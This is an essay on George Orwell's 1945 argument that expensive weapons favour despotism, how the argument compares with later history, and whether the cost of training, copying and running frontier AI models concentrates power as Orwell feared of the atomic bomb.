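# Orwell's "You and the Atomic Bomb" and the concentration of power through AI

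## What Orwell argued in October 1945

*You and the Atom Bomb* is an essay by the English novelist and journalist George Orwell, published in the left-wing London weekly *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Orwell wrote more about the bomb's price than its destructive force. He argued that expensive weapons favour despotism, while cheap ones give ordinary people a chance against their rulers. Because the bomb was "fantastically expensive", he expected it to leave power in fewer hands. The essay also contains an early use of the phrase "cold war". People now cite the essay in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because the most capable AI models are also expensive to build.

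The essay has been reprinted under two titles. The Orwell Foundation calls it "You and the Atom Bomb", while the Los Angeles Times, in *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013), calls it "You and the Atomic Bomb".

Orwell complained that the newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but almost nothing on the question that mattered, how difficult the bomb was to make. The public had learned what it did know through President Truman's refusal to share the secret. At a news conference on 8 October, Truman said that scientists everywhere already knew the science, but that the United States was keeping the engineering know-how (Truman Library, 1945). He doubted that other countries could use it, because they lacked the industrial plant, and declined to guess whether Russia might one day be able to do so. Britain had started the work with about $100 million, and the Americans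 had then spent more than $2 billion.

Orwell's figure of "three or four countries" able to build the bomb is not in that transcript. He drew it from Truman's remarks and "various comments" on them. *Atoms and Politics* (1945), published in The Spectator on the day Orwell's essay appeared, started from similar facts but reached a different conclusion. It predicted that Russia would soon catch up, and urged America to tell the other great powers what it knew and let the United Nations Security Council control the weapon. Orwell called the demand for international control "useless", and in a letter from London that August, Orwell (1945) had already described handing the secret to Russia as "carrying trustfulness a bit far".

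### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The bomb takes an enormous industrial effort, which only three or four countries can make.
2. When the dominant weapon of an age is expensive or hard to make, that age tends towards despotism. When the weapon is cheap and simple, the common people "have a chance".
3. States that own the bomb will tacitly agree never to use it on one another. They will use it, or threaten to, only against people who cannot hit back.

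Orwell therefore expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world. None could conquer another, a self-elected oligarchy would rule each one, and their subjects would have lost all power to revolt.

Orwell's argument also depended on the Soviet Union getting the bomb, since otherwise there would be one super-state and no balance. He accepted "the consensus of opinion" that it would do so within a few years.

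Orwell's argument depends mostly on his claim about weapons and despotism, or Orwell's rule. He never defined "dominant", but his examples make sense if the dominant weapon is the one that decides conflicts in a given period. It need not be the most destructive one, since armies also had cannon in the age of the musket. He classed tanks, battleships and bombing planes as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. His best example was the musket, which was fairly efficient between the invention of the flintlock and that of the percussion cap, yet so simple that almost any place could produce it. Orwell credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle that followed still allowed Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and even Tibetans to fight for their independence, "sometimes with success". After that,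 he thought, every military advance had helped the state against the individual and the industrial country against the backward one. He counted five states that could wage war on the grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945, and thought there might ultimately be only two.

Orwell hedged the rule. He had "no doubt" that there were exceptions, and he wrote only of what ages "tend" to be. A simple weapon gives "claws to the weak", but only "so long as there is no answer to it". If the strong find a cheap defence against it, its low price no longer helps the weak. The rule is also lopsided, since expensive weapons tend to bring despotism but cheap ones give the common people only a chance.

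The rifle does not quite fit Orwell's wording. He admitted it was "a comparatively complex thing", and by his rule a weapon that is hard to make should favour despotism. He counted it as democratic because scores of countries could produce it, smugglers could move it easily, and even a nation with no arms industry "could always get hold of rifles from one source or another". In this example, the weapon's political effect depends on who can obtain it, which is usually but not always determined by the cost and difficulty of making it.

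Before the facts about the bomb came out, people had imagined a "lonely lunatic in a laboratory" blowing up civilisation. Orwell thought that a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He did not say which was likelier. He thought the actual trend could be reversed, but named only one thing that might reverse it, the discovery of a weapon, or more broadly "a method of fighting", that did not depend on huge concentrations of industrial plant. Once the super-states were in place, he saw nothing that could upset the balance between them except slow changes in population.

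### Two claims about power

The essay makes two claims about the concentration of power that are easy to confuse. One is that fewer states, or other organisations, can act independently of the strongest states. The other is that rulers gain power over the people within their own state. Orwell separated the two when he wrote that a cheap bomb would have wiped out the distinction between great and small states and also weakened the state's power over the individual. Elsewhere he moved between them without marking the difference, as when he cited both the French Revolution, in which a people fought its own rulers, and the Boers and Moroccans, who fought empires.

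The concentration of power in a few states does not entail its concentration within each state. Two super-states could divide the world while one of them kept holding elections and voting out its government, and a world of two hundred fully independent countries could consist entirely of dictatorships. To connect the two kinds of concentration, Orwell needed to explain how a weapon that keeps foreign armies out also keeps subjects down, and he hardly did so for the bomb. A government can send tanks against a rising in its own capital, but using an atomic bomb there would destroy the capital. His remark about people "unable to retaliate" therefore fits colonies and small nations much better than the working class of London or Moscow.

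An expensive bomb could also weaken democracy in other ways. A month before Orwell's essay, the American editor Dwight Macdonald pointed out in the magazine *politics*, under the heading *The Bomb* (1945), that 125,000 construction and factory workers had helped build the weapon without knowing what it was. Macdonald asked what content the word "democracy" has left if a government can organise its citizens on that scale for a purpose they have never heard of. His argument depends on the secrecy and size of the organisation, and it holds whether or not the people could win a fight with the state.

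Towards the end of the essay, Orwell remarked that few people had yet considered what beliefs and "social structure" would prevail in an unconquerable state. He left the question open but returned to it over the next four years.

### What Orwell took from Burnham

Orwell took the picture of the super-states from *The Managerial Revolution*, a 1941 book by James Burnham, an American who had broken with Trotskyism. Orwell summarised the book's thesis in his May 1946 essay *Second Thoughts on James Burnham*. According to his summary, Burnham argues that capitalism is disappearing but socialism is not replacing it, and that power is passing to "managers", meaning executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers. Small independent states will give way to great super-states around the main industrial centres of Europe, Asia and America. These super-states will fight over the remaining territory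 but probably fail to conquer one another completely. Inside each, a talented elite will rule over a population of "semi-slaves".

Burnham had already described both kinds of concentration and the stalemate, but he was writing in 1940 and could not explain them by the atomic bomb. In 1945 Orwell added the bomb, which he argued would put its owners on equal terms and fix the arrangement in place. Burnham had expected Germany and Japan to be two of the three centres, so Orwell had to replace them, but he dismissed Burnham's mistake as a miscalculation that "does not affect the main argument".

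By May 1946 Orwell was much less forgiving of Burnham. He went through Burnham's forecasts one at a time (Germany would win the war, Germany would not attack Russia before beating Britain, Russia would break apart) and found that in each one Burnham had assumed "a continuation of the thing that is happening". He blamed the habit on power worship, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. The criticism also applies, at least in part, to his own October 1945 essay, where he had extended a trend of several decades into the future and called the drift "unmistakable".

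Orwell also changed his mind about how long such a world could last. In *Tribune* he had feared an epoch "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity". Seven months later he wrote that Burnham's everlasting slave empire would not come about or, if it did, "will not endure", because slavery could no longer support a stable society. One of his reasons was military. Hitler had attacked Russia while Britain was undefeated and America was preparing to fight, and Orwell thought blunders of that size were most likely in countries where public opinion has no power. But such a blunder is fatal only if an enemy can conquer the despotism, which he had said the bomb would prevent.

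### The idea before and after 1945

Orwell had linked cheap arms to popular power at least as early as the war. In 1940 he joined the Home Guard, Britain's part-time volunteer force against invasion. In the *Evening Standard* of 8 January 1941, he called the rifle on the wall of a worker's flat or cottage "the symbol of democracy". The website Orwell Today transcribes the article in *Orwell Aims Rifle at Colonel Blimp*.

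The causation there is the opposite of that in the 1945 rule, because freedom comes first and the rifle is a sign of it. Totalitarian states, Orwell argued, cannot let a factory worker take a rifle home, and the Home Guard "could only exist in a country where men feel themselves free". Later that year he gave the rifle a more active role. In Partisan Review's *London Letter* (1941) he reported that the training in guerrilla methods had "revolutionary implications" which many of the men understood perfectly well, and that nearly a million British working men now had rifles in their bedrooms and did not wish to give them up. A low price had not been enough to put the rifles there, since the government had to issue them and, after a struggle, agree that the men could keep them at home.

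Orwell's confidence in the nuclear truce wavered after the *Tribune* essay. In his 1946 piece on Burnham, he suggested that if Russia continued its existing policies, the result could only be a war with atomic bombs. A year later, in "Toward European Unity" (Partisan Review, 1947), he thought Europe was the only place where democratic socialism could become real soon enough "to prevent the dropping of the atom bombs". He considered a socialist United States of Europe "a very unlikely event" but saw no other hopeful objective. He did expect that there was still some time, perhaps ten or twenty years, before any country could again mobilise tens of millions of men.

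Orwell gave the fullest version of this argument in his novel *1984* (Orwell, 1949), in which the hero reads a forbidden book about three super-states, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia. The book's supposed author is Emmanuel Goldstein, the regime's official enemy, so its claims are not simply Orwell's forecasts. They do follow the 1945 essay closely, with some changes. The book keeps the tacit agreement but places it after a nuclear war. Some hundreds of bombs fall in the 1950s, the ruling groups realise that a few more would end organised society "and hence their own power", and the bombing stops without any formal agreement. The super-states are also unconquerable for reasons that have little to do with the bomb. They are evenly matched, and oceans, land spaces and large populations protect them.

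Goldstein's book also answers the question Orwell had left open about life inside such a state. In the past, Goldstein writes, rulers had to limit their illusions, because a state that lied to itself about guns or aeroplanes would sooner or later lose a war. Without the danger of conquest, that constraint disappears. Goldstein concludes that the rulers of an unconquerable state are absolute "as the Pharaohs or the Caesars could not be". This argument supplies the missing step from the concentration of power among states to its concentration within a state. It also removes the basis for the hope of 1946 that despotisms would destroy themselves through their own mistakes.

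Unconquerability explains only part of Oceania's permanence. Goldstein lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, misrule so bad that the masses revolt, the rise of a strong and discontented middle group, and loss of its own will to govern. Unconquerability prevents only the first. The Party guards against the others with propaganda, control of education, and two-way television that lets the police watch any citizen who matters at any hour. Orwell's 1945 rule about weapons does not cover these methods. In *Tribune*, slow population changes had offered a faint way out, but in the novel Orwell writes that a government with wide powers "can easily avert" them.

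### Where "cold war" came from

In the *Tribune* essay, Orwell described a state that was unconquerable and "in a permanent state of 'cold war' with its neighbours". The neighbours are most naturally the other super-states, since by this point in the essay two or three of them have divided the world. The closing lines, about an end to large wars and a "peace that is no peace", support this reading. Cold war in Orwell's sense is a lasting armed stalemate between states that cannot conquer one another. He used the phrase to describe a condition, not yet as a name for the quarrel between Washington and Moscow. *Cold War Origins Genealogy of the term*, an encyclopedia entry from American Foreign Relations, instead reads it as a relation between the strong and the weak, with nuclear powers intimidating the countries around them. The essay does mention such intimidation, but several paragraphs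 earlier and without the phrase.

Orwell did not coin the term "cold war", but he was apparently the first to apply it to the world after 1945, according to Oxford University Press' *George Orwell and the origin of the term 'cold war'* (2015). *Cold War*, a history of the term by Berlin's AlliiertenMuseum (Allied Museum), dismisses one popular candidate for its origin, the fourteenth-century Castilian Don Juan Manuel, who wrote of a "tepid" war that an 1860 edition changed to a "cold" one. The German socialist Eduard Bernstein has a better claim. In 1893 he described the European arms race as cold warfare: "There is no shooting, but there is bleeding." He used the phrase again in May 1914. The earliest known use in English is a heading in the American magazine *The Nation* of 26 March 1938, "Hitler's Cold War", which the librarian Shapiro (2002) reported in *Major Antedating of "Cold War"*.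 In the summer of 1939, the British economist Graham Hutton wrote of "the current kind of 'cold war' or 'hot peace'".

Few people noticed Orwell's phrase "cold war". American Heritage (1997) recounts that it also had little effect when the London *Observer* wrote in March 1946 of Russia making a "cold war" on Britain. The phrase caught on in America the next year. On 16 April 1947 the financier Bernard Baruch told the legislature of South Carolina that "we are today in the midst of a cold war", words he credited to the journalist Herbert Bayard Swope. From 2 September the columnist Walter Lippmann published a series of newspaper articles under the title "Cold War", and then a book. Within a fortnight the term was in both *The New York Times* and the London *Times*. Swope remembered thinking of it around 1939, and Lippmann traced it to French expressions of the 1930s; neither mentioned Orwell.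 In 1948 a speaker in the House of Commons was still calling it "the 'cold war', as the Americans call it".

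## How the rule and the forecast compare with history

Orwell did not say how to measure "expensive", so anyone testing his rule has to choose a measure. It could be the price of one weapon, the price of destroying a given target, or the number of people a ruler must recruit and keep loyal to use the weapon. These can differ greatly. The atomic bomb took a vast industrial effort to develop, but an aircraft with a crew of twelve destroyed Hiroshima with it.

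Which measure matters depends on how people win freedom from their rulers. If they have to outfight the government, the price of a single weapon matters, because they must get their own. The number of soldiers a weapon requires matters if people win freedom because the government needs them to fight. Orwell mostly wrote as if people had to outfight their rulers, but much of the later evidence better fits the explanation that rulers needed them as soldiers.

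### Arms and democratisation since 1820

The most direct test is *Jumping the Gun* (2023), by the political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender. They tracked the spread of 29 military technologies, from early firearms to combat helicopters, through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. They found that these weapons spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, and held back democratisation by helping autocrats suppress popular resistance.

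According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, an autocracy with the most advanced arms is about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become a democracy in any given year than one with the least advanced. Over ten years that comes to roughly 12 points. *The Perils of Modern Arms*, Hariri and Wingender's paper on the same research, reports that at the same income per head, autocracies with better arms than the median were only half as likely to democratise as the rest.

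A correlation like this could mislead, because a ruler who expects a revolt may buy better weapons. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a country's arms for reasons unconnected with its own politics. Their instrument was the adoption of weapons in other countries, with nearer countries counting for more. If a country's neighbours buy tanks, it tends to buy tanks too, whatever its people think of the government. The analysis uses only the part of a country's arms level that its neighbours' purchases predict. This method requires that the neighbours' weapons affect the country's politics only through its own arms. They might also affect it in other ways, since a well-armed neighbour can start a war or make people afraid of one.

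Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis of 169 countries with the original data and code. They gave recent weapons more weight than old ones and left out one country, decade or region at a time. The main results held, although some became less statistically significant under the new weights.

Their checks on the instrument were less reassuring. Hariri and Wingender had reported that it was not correlated with GDP per head, trade, wars or militarised disputes. Sen and colleagues shuffled the instrument at random 1,000 times and compared the shuffled correlations with the real ones. For each of the four variables, no more than 21 of the shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the real one, which suggests that the instrument is related to all of them. The test is rough, however, because shuffling a finished instrument destroys its smooth movement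 over time and between neighbours, which probably makes the real correlations look more significant than they are. They did not run a better version, which would have taken about ten days of computing. The causal claim is therefore plausible, but less secure than the correlation.

In *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) extended the data to 2023 and examined what happens after a popular resistance movement begins. In autocracies with less advanced arms than the median, the likelihood of democratisation was 15 percentage points higher a year later. In better-armed autocracies, the increase was small and statistically insignificant. Advanced arms did not make military coups less likely, which makes sense because the people who stage them hold the weapons.

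Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule in support of their findings. They argue that representative government took hold in Western Europe just as inexpensive small arms were replacing costly cavalry, and that tanks and aircraft later shifted the advantage back to despots. But their explanation of the later period almost reverses Orwell's. Modern weapons cost more apiece than muskets and cannon, they write, but cause far more destruction per dollar and per soldier, so repression became cheaper and a small loyal force could hold off a large crowd. Orwell's rule fits this account if "expensive" means the price of one tank, which a crowd cannot afford, but not if it means what the government pays to stay in power.

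The data are inconclusive because they measure how advanced a government's weapons are, not their price. The index counts the technologies a state has adopted, so a magazine rifle raises the state's score as much as a tank does, although Orwell classed rifles as democratic. The data also cover only what governments own, so they don't show whether ordinary people could get the same weapons.

The studies also don't cover the atomic bomb. Hariri and Wingender included only conventional arms. Because they were studying internal repression, they also left out weapons that governments rarely use at home, such as ballistic missiles. That reason applies even more strongly to nuclear weapons. The version published in 2026 adds missiles.

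The studies also show how a ruler can be very strong at home while having little power abroad. Orwell thought that weapons that are hard to make would leave backward countries helpless, but a poor country can import what it cannot make. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, published in The Journal of Politics, describes how countries outside the West have adopted new arms much faster than other new technology since at least 1850. Hariri and Wingender call the result a "coercive imbalance", in which rulers get modern weapons while the society they rule is still too poor and unorganised to demand much of them.

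### Mass armies and the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski reached Orwell's conclusion by considering how many soldiers states needed. He argued that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, that governments which needed millions of conscripts had to give them political rights, and that this pressure eased once tanks and aircraft made mass armies obsolete. In his account, rifles helped ordinary people because the state needed them as soldiers, so they could gain rights without using the rifles against the government.

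The rise and fall of the mass army is well documented, although the rifle may deserve less of the credit than Andreski gave it. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compiled the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They found a jump after 1859, when France became the first country to make serious military use of railways, and a decline after about 1970, as precision weapons arrived. Before railways, an army had to live mostly off the land it marched through, and an army of a million men would soon have starved. They found no comparable jump with the French Revolution, which Orwell attributed to the musket and which many scholars say invented the nation in arms. Because they were explaining the size of armies, and treated political rights as one possible cause of it, their work does not show that mass armies won anyone the vote.

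Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested that directly in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. They used all the data they had since 1817 on countries where some men still lacked the vote, and found 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. Without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5 percent a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. Conscription had no such link with votes for women, whom almost no state conscripted, which makes it less likely that a general trend towards reform explains the result.

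Ingesson and colleagues also tested whether governments were rewarding their soldiers or were afraid of them. Fear should have been greatest just after a war, when armed men were coming home, and should have led to broader reforms than extending the vote. They found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even after wars. A state could extend the vote without becoming a democracy. In 1871 the new German Empire gave all men over 25 the vote, but the chancellor answered to the emperor and voters could not remove him. So there is decent evidence that states bargained with men they needed, and much less that armed men forced democracy on their rulers. On either account, most people are worse off when a weapon needs few people to operate it.

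### Longbows and drones

Orwell listed the longbow among democratic weapons, but it may have been popular with rulers who were already secure. In a 2015 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economists Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson asked why only England made the longbow a mainstay of its army, while France and Scotland kept to the crossbow, which Allen and Leeson consider inferior. The longbow was cheap and easy to make but took long practice to use well, so a king who wanted archers had to train many of his subjects. Ambitious nobles could then recruit those subjects for a rebellion. Allen and Leeson argue that English kings were secure enough to accept this risk and that French and Scottish kings were not.

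If this explanation of the longbow is right, the causation runs at least partly from politics to weapons. A cheap weapon may be common in freer or more stable countries because nervous rulers elsewhere keep it out. Orwell made much the same point in 1941 about the rifle on the cottage wall. The weak point in the explanation is its claim that England was stable. English nobles deposed Richard II in 1399 and a few decades later fought the Wars of the Roses, with longbows on both sides. Even so, the longbow counts against any simple version of the rule, because it was cheap everywhere and most rulers did without it.

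Small drones look like the present-day weapon that best fits Orwell's hopes. In Ukraine, drones that cost a few hundred dollars regularly destroy armoured vehicles that cost millions, and in June 2025 Ukraine's security service used small drones, smuggled into Russia on lorries, to burn strategic bombers on their airfields. Myanmar is a better test than a war between two states, because the rebels there faced their own army. After the 2021 coup they fitted commercial drones with explosives and did a good deal of damage. The army then bought jammers and many drones of its own, and by 2025 it was regaining ground. The rebels' cheap weapon had gone without what Orwell called an "answer" for perhaps three years.

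### The forecast of 1945

Orwell forecast the relations between the great powers well. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, within the few years he had allowed. Two armed blocs opposed each other for the next four decades, but their leading states never fought an open war with each other. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

It is less clear that this happened for the reason Orwell gave. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, in his 1986 essay *The Long Peace*, credited nuclear weapons and other factors, including the simplicity of a world with only two great powers. The political scientist John Mueller replied two years later that the bomb was essentially irrelevant, because the memory of the Second World War and general satisfaction with the postwar order would have deterred both sides anyway. A single Cold War is too little evidence to settle the question, and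 it came so close to disaster in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that luck must be part of the explanation.

The rest of the forecast did badly. Nuclear powers did threaten weaker peoples, as Orwell expected, but the threats did not stop revolts. Indonesia, Vietnam and Algeria all fought their way out of European empires between 1945 and 1962. The United States then lost a war in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost one in Afghanistan, against opponents with no nuclear weapons. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. In *The Global Cold War*, the historian Odd Arne Westad argues that the most important parts of the Cold War concerned political and social change in the Third World, which Orwell's essay had treated as a place for super-states to bully.

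Superior arms help when one state fights another. Hariri and Wingender found that among 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, attackers with more advanced arms than their targets won 89 percent of the time, while attackers with less advanced arms won 50 percent. But their sample leaves out colonial wars and rebellions, the conflicts in which Orwell expected the weak to be helpless.

Super-states also proved able to collapse. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it owned tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Orwell foresaw that possibility no better than anyone else, as the Los Angeles Times remarked. In August of that year, hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to save the old order, but the attempt failed within three days, partly because soldiers would not fire on the crowds. Tanks, which Orwell called "tyrannical" weapons, still needed crews who would obey orders, so AI that could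 replace soldiers bears on his argument.

Democracy also spread. Greece, Portugal and Spain became democracies in the 1970s, much of Latin America in the 1980s, and Eastern Europe after 1989. Gaddis opens his 2005 history of the Cold War with Orwell writing *1984*, and treats the world of the novel as a reasonable fear that did not come true. Even the effect of conventional arms seems to have weakened during the Cold War. Hariri and Wingender found that autocracies with less advanced arms have democratised about twice as often as other autocracies since 1816, but that most of the difference comes from the years before the Second World War and after 1989. So the rule looks weakest in the decades Orwell's forecast covered.

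Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, including Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, not just two or three super-states. South Africa also built six bombs and then dismantled them. Later bombs took much less effort than the first, because their makers knew that a bomb could be built and roughly how. North Korea partly supports Orwell, since it is a despotism that the bomb has made very hard to invade. But it was a despotism long before its first test in 2006, and it is not a super-state.

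A defender of Orwell could say that he was right about weapons in general but picked the wrong one. The atomic bomb decided none of the wars in Algeria, Vietnam or Afghanistan. Assault rifles, mines and mortars did far more to decide them, and these are cheap and easy to smuggle, so the outcomes fit his rule. I think this is the most charitable reading, but if we can identify the dominant weapon only by waiting to see who wins, we can't use the rule to forecast anything.

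### Secrecy and the president

Orwell can also be defended on the ground that the bomb did concentrate power inside the democracies, though it produced nothing like the despotism he feared. The American historian Garry Wills makes this case in *Bomb Power* (2010). The wartime bomb project had secret funding and answered to almost nobody outside the executive, and Wills argues that it became the model for later American government, with its classified budgets, intelligence agencies and permanent state of emergency. Congress has not formally declared war since 1942. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and Wills thinks this power made people defer to presidents on much else.

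In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry goes further and argues that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy. A conventional war requires the consent of many people, because legislators must authorise it and soldiers must keep agreeing to fight it. A nuclear war requires only a president and a small number of officers. This takes the mass-army argument to its limit and adds a step missing from Orwell's essay, which is that a bomb can free a ruler from needing the public's cooperation even though it is useless against a crowd.

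The British government needed little consent to build its own atomic bomb. In January 1947, fifteen months after Orwell's essay, a handful of ministers in Clement Attlee's Labour government decided to build it without consulting the full cabinet. Parliament did not learn of the decision until the following year.

However, the history of presidential control is less sinister than Wills and Scarry make it sound. The historian Alex Wellerstein has traced it to 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, when President Truman ordered that the army drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission. The order took the decision away from generals, who had been treating the bomb much like any other weapon, and gave it to an elected civilian. Congress had no part in the decision before or after. Americans have continued to vote presidents out of office, and each one has handed the weapons over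 to a successor. With the bomb, voters and legislators lost their say over one enormous decision, along with a good deal of information about what their governments were doing.

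## Whether AI is expensive in Orwell's sense

Orwell's essay entered the debate about AI without its argument about cost. On 13 February 2023, the mathematician Geordie Williamson gave a talk called *What can the working mathematician expect from deep learning?* at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics. Deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, trains neural networks with many layers. That July, Siobhan Roberts reported in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* that Williamson had opened by adapting Orwell's first sentence. Orwell had complained that the atomic bomb had aroused too little discussion, considering how likely everyone was to be "blown to pieces by it" within five years. Williamson replaced the bomb with deep learning, and "blown to pieces" with "profoundly affected".

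Williamson worked at the University of Sydney and had collaborated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, since 2020. The adapted line is a complaint about silence and does not mention cost or tyranny. In June 2023 Williamson again urged mathematicians and computer scientists to help steer AI, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023). Williamson's survey *Is Deep Learning a Useful Tool for the Pure Mathematician?* (2023) treats access to expensive models only as a practical limit, and covers methods that mathematicians can use "without access to these large models".

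Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applied Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour despotism. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) recalled thinking in November 2022 that large language models looked like tanks, since only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to make them. By August 2025 he saw reasons to hope that they would turn out more like muskets, because more companies could build them and some useful models were small enough to run on a personal computer.

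Stanley proposed three tests. The first is whether training the models people want remains "big science", like the Manhattan Project, or comes within reach of many organisations. The second is whether good models run on local hardware, where no company can censor them or read the user's questions. The third is whether open models stay strong enough to prevent a monopoly. He did not think cost settles the matter, because design and law can work against a technology's natural tendency. The photocopier helped Soviet dissidents, for instance, but a manufacturer can make it leave a hidden mark that identifies the machine.

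Applying the tests requires separating four costs: training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), copying it, running it, and catching up with it. Orwell could treat "expensive" as one property because a factory that makes one rifle can make a thousand more at a similar price each. The first copy of an AI model, however, may cost billions of dollars and the second almost nothing.

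### Training a frontier model

In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom won the main competition in image recognition. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie, 2026) traces the growth from that network to a data centre in Louisiana whose footprint would cover much of Manhattan. In between, the computation used to train the best models grew four- to fivefold a year. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train.

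In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, the second part of his series, Stanley (2025) thought that this phase might be ending because larger models were bringing smaller improvements and the later stages of training cost only tens of millions of dollars, which many organisations can afford. He called the outlook unclear, and spending has since risen.

AI companies rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so their total spending is a better guide. In *The finances of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates this spending from company disclosures and press reports. It puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about ninety times the earlier rate. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. These sums also pay for answering customers' questions, and OpenAI's computing power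 in 2025 was split roughly evenly between that and research. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training alone, apparently in 2025, when its total expenses were about $9.7 billion.

The Americans had spent $2 billion on the atomic bomb by 1945, or about $35 billion in today's money. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. On Stanley's first test, then, frontier AI is like the tank, and it is much more expensive than it was in 2022.

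### Who owns the computing power

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent and that their share had been falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but smuggling is probably too small to close the gap. The gap is also visible in individual sites. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

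The companies that make the best models often rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI. Nobody could have rented a uranium enrichment plant in 1945, so the rental market makes AI more accessible than the bomb was, at least to anyone who can raise the money and whom the owners will accept as a customer.

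There is also computing power left to rent. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The share left for others may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and doubts that such growth can continue for long without an economic transformation.

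### Copying a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it for the price of storage and a download. By August 2025 the website Hugging Face offered more than 1.9 million models for free. An open-weight model, one whose weights are public, spreads more easily than the rifles Orwell admired, which smugglers had to carry across a border.

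But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. Customers send questions to the companies' computers and get answers back, and the companies can refuse to serve them. Whether anyone else can have a copy therefore depends on the owner, much as the British worker's rifle in 1941 depended on the government that issued it. Once the weights are out, they are hard to recall. When Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers in 2023, the weights leaked, and the company's takedown requests did not stop them from spreading.

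Owners have various reasons to publish their models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that people may lose privacy and control if only a few companies have the most powerful AI. Meta released an open-weight model the same day, according to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF). Meta also has a commercial motive to make this argument, because it competes with those companies.

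Published models vary in how open they are. Stanley (2025) notes in *Open vs. Closed* that LLaMA was released with little more than its weights, while the Chinese company DeepSeek added a detailed account of its methods and a permissive licence but did not release its training data. People can use and modify a model with the weights alone. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the Chinese government's censorship, although it is unclear how thoroughly such retraining works. Building a better successor also requires the data, methods and chips.

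### Running a model

The cost of running AI has fallen very fast for work of the same quality. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same rate as a fall of about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. If the trend holds, a job that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

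The price of their best-known example fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026) calculates the drop as roughly 725-fold in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, while the average rate would have produced a drop of about 47-fold over 18 months. Earlier estimates reviewed in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the score. The 13-fold figure is an average over uneven cases, and a real job may not get cheaper as quickly as a benchmark question.

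Most of the fall has come from better models and software. Epoch AI calculates that the performance per dollar of chips has improved by only about 49 percent a year.

The calculation holds quality fixed, but the best models keep improving, so running them has not become cheap. They now work through a problem in many steps before answering and take in much longer documents, both of which use more computation. As a result, the cost of running frontier models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. People also use AI more as it gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has grown faster than unit costs have fallen, so total spending keeps rising.

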